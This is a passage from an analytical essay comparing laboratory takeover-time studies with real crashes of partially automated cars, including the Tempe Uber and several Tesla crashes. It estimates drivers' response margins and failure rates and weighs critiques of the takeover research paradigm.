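Police measured the car's braking at 0.92 g on the same road in Tempe. At the end of the curve, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph. It needed 22 metres to stop, which left 2.6 seconds in which to start braking.

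The NTSB's stricter figure of 1.9 seconds apparently comes from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop from the 3.9 seconds before impact. At full speed, the car would cover its 22-metre stopping distance in 1.1 seconds, so 1.1 seconds is the right amount to subtract. (The remaining difference arises mainly because the car was already slowing for a turn, while the formula assumes a constant speed.)

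Assuming a braking rate of 0.92 g would raise the margin in San Antonio only from 9.4 to 10.0 seconds, which matters little, but in Philadelphia it would raise the margin from 2.7 to 3.3 seconds, enough to change the outcome for many drivers.

### How many alerted drivers would have stopped

The average takeover time in the studies collected by Zhang and colleagues is 2.72 seconds. This is far shorter than the San Antonio margin, about equal to the Philadelphia margin at 71 mph, and slightly longer than the Tempe margin.

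The standard deviation reported with this average measures variation between experimental conditions, not between drivers. Liang and colleagues list standard deviations between drivers for 28 conditions from three studies. These range from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds and average about 1.2 seconds.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many drivers would have braked too late to stop if a takeover request had sounded as soon as the hazard came into view. It assumes that takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. The typical group in the table has a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. The slow group has a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds, matching the slowest of the 28 conditions, in which older drivers were reading when a non-urgent request came.

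| Crash | Response margin | Too late to stop, typical group | Too late to stop, slow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 74.7 mph | 9.4 seconds | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| Philadelphia, 71 mph | At most 2.7 seconds | 42% | 83% |
| Philadelphia, if at 45 mph | 6.5 seconds | 1% | 12% |
| Tempe, from the end of the curve | 2.6 seconds | 46% | 86% |

The smallest percentages depend on the far end of an assumed curve, so they show only that such failures would be rare. Even so, slow responses like those recorded in laboratories cannot plausibly explain the San Antonio crash, because nearly all the older readers would have stopped in time if something had alerted them when the Honda came into view.

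The Philadelphia and Tempe crashes allowed much less time to respond. Even if a takeover request had come when the hazard first became visible, more than 40% of typical drivers would have braked too late to stop. The two Tesla crashes for which a margin can be estimated were similar. With braking at 0.7 g, which is gentler than earlier estimates for these crashes assumed, the Williston driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking if the lorry's turn became obvious five seconds before impact. The Culver City driver had about 2.1 to 3.1 seconds, so about 30% to 66% of typical drivers would have braked too late to stop. In four of the five crashes, then, an average laboratory response would have been close to the latest that still allowed a complete stop.

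Braking slightly too late is still much better than not braking. In Tempe, a driver who took 2.72 seconds from the end of the curve would have slowed to about 15 mph by the point of impact instead of 39, and Elaine Herzberg might have walked out of the car's path. In Philadelphia, a driver who took four seconds would have hit the Elantra at about 53 mph instead of 72.

Researchers recommend giving drivers more than the average takeover time. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that ten studies suggested with the takeover times in the same studies. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the suggested budget was 6.00 seconds longer, or nearly nine seconds in total. The equivalent figure in a crash is the hazard-visible time. This was about 12 seconds in San Antonio, at most five in Philadelphia, 3.9 from the end of the curve in Tempe, and three to four in Culver City.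 Only the San Antonio driver had more time than the average suggested budget.

### Drivers missing from the average

These estimates assume that every driver eventually responds. Suppose instead that 100 drivers receive a takeover request, 95 respond in 2.5 seconds on average, and five never respond. Researchers who average the recorded times would report 2.5 seconds, the same as if all 100 had responded. With the San Antonio margin, 95 drivers would stop and five would crash at full speed.

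The average can even get worse when an alert prevents crashes. Suppose a new alert cuts half a second from the times of the 95 but still fails to rouse the other five. The average improves to 2.0 seconds, and the same five people crash. A second alert leaves the 95 unchanged but gets the other five to brake after eight seconds, which prevents all five crashes and raises the average to about 2.8 seconds. A designer who compared average takeover times would choose the first alert, even though it prevents no crashes.

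A median would hardly help, because adding five very slow drivers to 95 others barely changes it. The share of drivers who act within the margin would show the difference, but it has to be calculated from everyone who received the request.

Small studies can miss such failures even when researchers count them correctly. If each driver has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that 30 drivers all succeed is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. An experiment with 30 participants and no failures is therefore compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from close to zero to nearly 10%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If one driver in 100 would fail, a study of 30 people has a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

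Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had about 20 participants. If all 20 succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 participants with no failures, and lowering it to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. Pooling the 4,556 people in the 129 studies does not solve the problem, because the published averages leave out drivers who never responded.

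In Gothenburg, 33 drivers received a takeover request before the inflatable car appeared. None of them crashed, so by the same arithmetic the upper limit on their crash rate is about 9%. That is well below the 27% of drivers who hit the same object without a request, so something about the new conditions probably helped. But a crash rate of 5% could easily have produced no crashes in a group this small.

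Martens and Zhang, both members of Zhang's team, emphasise this limitation in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), where they describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The 2019 review suggests that crashes may involve times beyond the 99.999th percentile. An experiment would need about 100,000 drivers to produce one such case on average. No simulator study approaches that number, but a large fleet of cars can produce such cases regularly.

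### Explanations for the gap

None of the crash drivers received a takeover request in time to use it, which is the most visible difference between the two kinds of evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 486 of the 520 averages come from conditions with a request, and their mean is 2.75 seconds. The 34 from conditions without one have a shorter mean, 2.40 seconds, probably because they tend to come from Level 2 experiments in which participants were watching the road. But when a single study tested both conditions, drivers without a request took 0.58 seconds longer.

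Half a second is small compared with the 9.4 seconds available in San Antonio. If the lack of a request explains that crash, a request must determine whether a driver acts at all. The Gothenburg results support this, and the Tempe operator and the San Antonio driver both responded promptly to alerts earlier in their trips. However, the Gothenburg drivers who used adaptive cruise control avoided the obstacle without a request, probably because they were already steering.

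Crash files also leave out drivers who braked in time. That alone could explain the whole contrast between prompt volunteers and unresponsive crash drivers, even if the laboratory times were accurate.

It explains less well how long the hazards were visible. Suppose every driver was travelling at 67 mph, could brake at 0.7 g, and had the response times of the typical laboratory group, counted from when the hazard came into view. About one in 300 would fail to stop for a hazard visible for ten seconds, compared with at least four in ten for a hazard visible for two to five seconds. NHTSA's sample of Tesla crashes contains 19 in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more and 42 in which it was visible for two to five seconds. For attentive drivers to produce those numbers, hazards visible for ten seconds or more would have to be at least about 50 times as common as those visible for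 two to five seconds.

That is possible, because nobody has counted the hazards that drivers avoided, and NHTSA did not publish the cars' speeds. But observations of everyday driving show that drivers look away for longer with automation on, which is a simpler explanation for why they hit hazards that were visible for a long time. Selection is a good reason not to treat the crash drivers as typical, but it is not a reason to doubt that they were inattentive for a long time.

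Expecting a request may also make volunteers faster than drivers on the road. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a request responded 0.54 seconds sooner, and that a second takeover was one second faster than the first. Adding both amounts to the average gives about 4.3 seconds, though this probably counts some of the same effect twice. That is less than half the San Antonio margin but well above the margins in Philadelphia and Tempe. Expectation could therefore decide the outcome when time is short, but its effect is too small to explain why a driver with nine seconds does nothing.

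Green argues in *Takeover Time* that volunteers are on high alert and on their best behaviour, and that experiments never test intoxicated drivers. The second claim is too strong, since Zhang and colleagues cite research by Wiedemann and colleagues on alcohol and takeovers. But it fairly describes most of the evidence, and it matters for the Philadelphia crash because the driver was drunk. The 2.7-second margin is barely enough for a typical sober volunteer, and it would probably have been too short for her even if she had been looking at the road.

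Critics also object that experiments are too short for drivers to become tired or bored. The median driving time across 91 takeover experiments was 36 minutes. The crash trips were similar in length. The San Antonio driver had been travelling for about 30 minutes, the Tempe operator had spent 39 minutes on public roads, and the Williston trip lasted 41 minutes. In some experiments, people drove for one and a half to three hours, and tired participants could still take over quickly when asked.

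A more important difference is the months of use before the trip. The San Antonio driver had driven his car more than 11,000 miles, and an experiment of an hour or two cannot reproduce the confidence that comes from so many safe trips.

Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, from Summala's 2000 review of braking in ordinary driving, which distinguished a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Participants in an urgent experiment have a strong reason to hurry, so the experiment measures something close to their ability, whereas a driver who believes the car will slow by itself has no reason to hurry.

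The effect of motivation on takeover time seems to depend on whether drivers face a deadline. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in the review by Liang and colleagues, drivers with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over in 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds on average. The longest budget was five times the shortest but added only about a second. When University of Southampton researchers gave drivers no urgent reason to respond, one driver took 25.7 seconds. Alerted drivers therefore seem to take slightly longer when they have more time, and occasionally much longer when they see no urgency.

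Motivation in this sense fits the Gothenburg drivers who watched the obstacle approach and waited for the car to act. It could fit the Philadelphia driver too, if she was looking at the road. It does not fit the Tempe operator, who began steering about a second after she looked up. She had no reason to respond earlier because she had not seen Herzberg.

Finally, most experiments simulate more advanced automation than the production cars had. Of the 520 averages, 458 come from Level 3 or above and 62 from Level 2. The Level 2 averages are shorter, at 2.14 seconds compared with 2.80. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Level 3 experiments give drivers longer time budgets, less urgent situations and more handheld tasks. The level of automation therefore doesn't explain why the laboratory results differ from the Tesla and Ford crashes, and running more Level 2 experiments of the same kind would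 widen the gap.

The automation level matters because a Level 2 car is not guaranteed to issue a takeover request to a driver who is reading. Experimenters will not reproduce that situation if they tell participants to supervise a Level 2 car and then measure how quickly those who comply respond.

### The case that laboratory times mislead

The harshest criticism of takeover experiments comes from de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), who argue in their commentary *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that most such research bears little resemblance to real automated driving. Two of them helped to build the field. Joost de Winter co-wrote the review of 129 studies, and Neville Stanton worked on the Southampton experiment.

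Their main example is the seven-second time budget. At 120 km/h, a car has to recognise the hazard from 233 metres away to give that much notice. They doubt that sensors can do this reliably, and they ask why a car that could would hand a potentially lethal situation to a person instead of braking. The standard experiment therefore assumes a car that can identify a distant obstacle but can't stop for it, whereas the cars that crashed failed to recognise the danger in time.

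They also suspect that researchers favour budgets of five to seven seconds because the resulting data are easy to analyse. The manoeuvre is exciting but achievable in that time. With less time, some participants would crash and complicate the analysis, and with much more, takeover times would vary too widely to compare easily. If they are right, experimenters have chosen the conditions where failures are least likely to appear.

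The critics also cite records of automated test cars. A person initiated about three-quarters of 159,840 switch-offs of the automation, usually before the car had detected a problem. In the laboratory, by contrast, drivers received a takeover request in 93% of the conditions. The commentary overstates this point when it describes real practice as having no takeover requests, since by its own figures the system initiated about 40,000 of the switch-offs. The argument about sensors also has limits. A car can get the location of roadworks or a motorway exit from a map, as de Winter and colleagues acknowledge, and it may need a driver because a sensor has failed rather than because it has detected an obstacle.

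Neither exception helps someone who uses laboratory times to judge whether a human is an adequate safeguard. Suppose Uber had done this for Tempe. The radar detected Herzberg from 350 feet (107 metres), which gives a response margin of about 4.3 seconds. Around 90% of typical laboratory drivers would respond within that time, so the operator would have seemed a good but imperfect backup. But the calculation is valid only if something alerts the operator at the moment of detection. Nothing did, and she was looking down, so the safety judgement would have been badly wrong even if the laboratory time was accurate.

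### The case that they answer a different question

The crash investigations don't contradict the laboratory estimates of how quickly people respond to a takeover request. The Tempe operator and new Tesla users both took about three seconds to respond to an alert on the road. Their tasks were easier than avoiding a collision, but their response times don't suggest that ordinary drivers respond to a clear instruction several times more slowly than laboratory volunteers.

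On this view, the crash timelines measure whether a driver was supervising the car, which takeover experiments were never meant to test. A long period without driver action before a crash would not show that drivers are slow to take control once alerted.

The laboratory results can also help designers calculate how far from an obstacle a car must issue a takeover request. At the San Antonio driver's speed, an average laboratory driver needs 91 metres to respond and 81 metres to stop, so the car would have had to issue a request at least 172 metres from the Honda. To give 99% of the typical group enough time, it would have had to issue the request about 300 metres away. In Philadelphia, the Ford's sensors registered the stationary Elantra only 49 feet (15 metres) away, which was too close for a workable request.

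This calculation partly supports the critics, because a car that could reliably identify a stopped vehicle from 300 metres would have ample room to brake by itself. But it also shows that their complaint is more about how takeover times are used than about the measurements. The times are informative about cars that can give early, dependable warnings, but misleading when applied to other cars.

The San Antonio driver's second alert is the hardest evidence to place. It sounded with 5.6 seconds of the response margin left, about twice the average laboratory takeover time. If the alert counts as a prompt to take over, the driver had enough time by laboratory standards but failed to use it.

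However, the alert prompted him only to look at the road, and five seconds before impact, with 2.6 seconds of margin left, he was looking at the screen again. A driver who was just slow to respond would have kept his eyes on the road while deciding what to do. His return to the screen suggests he had satisfied the alert without noticing that the Honda was stationary.
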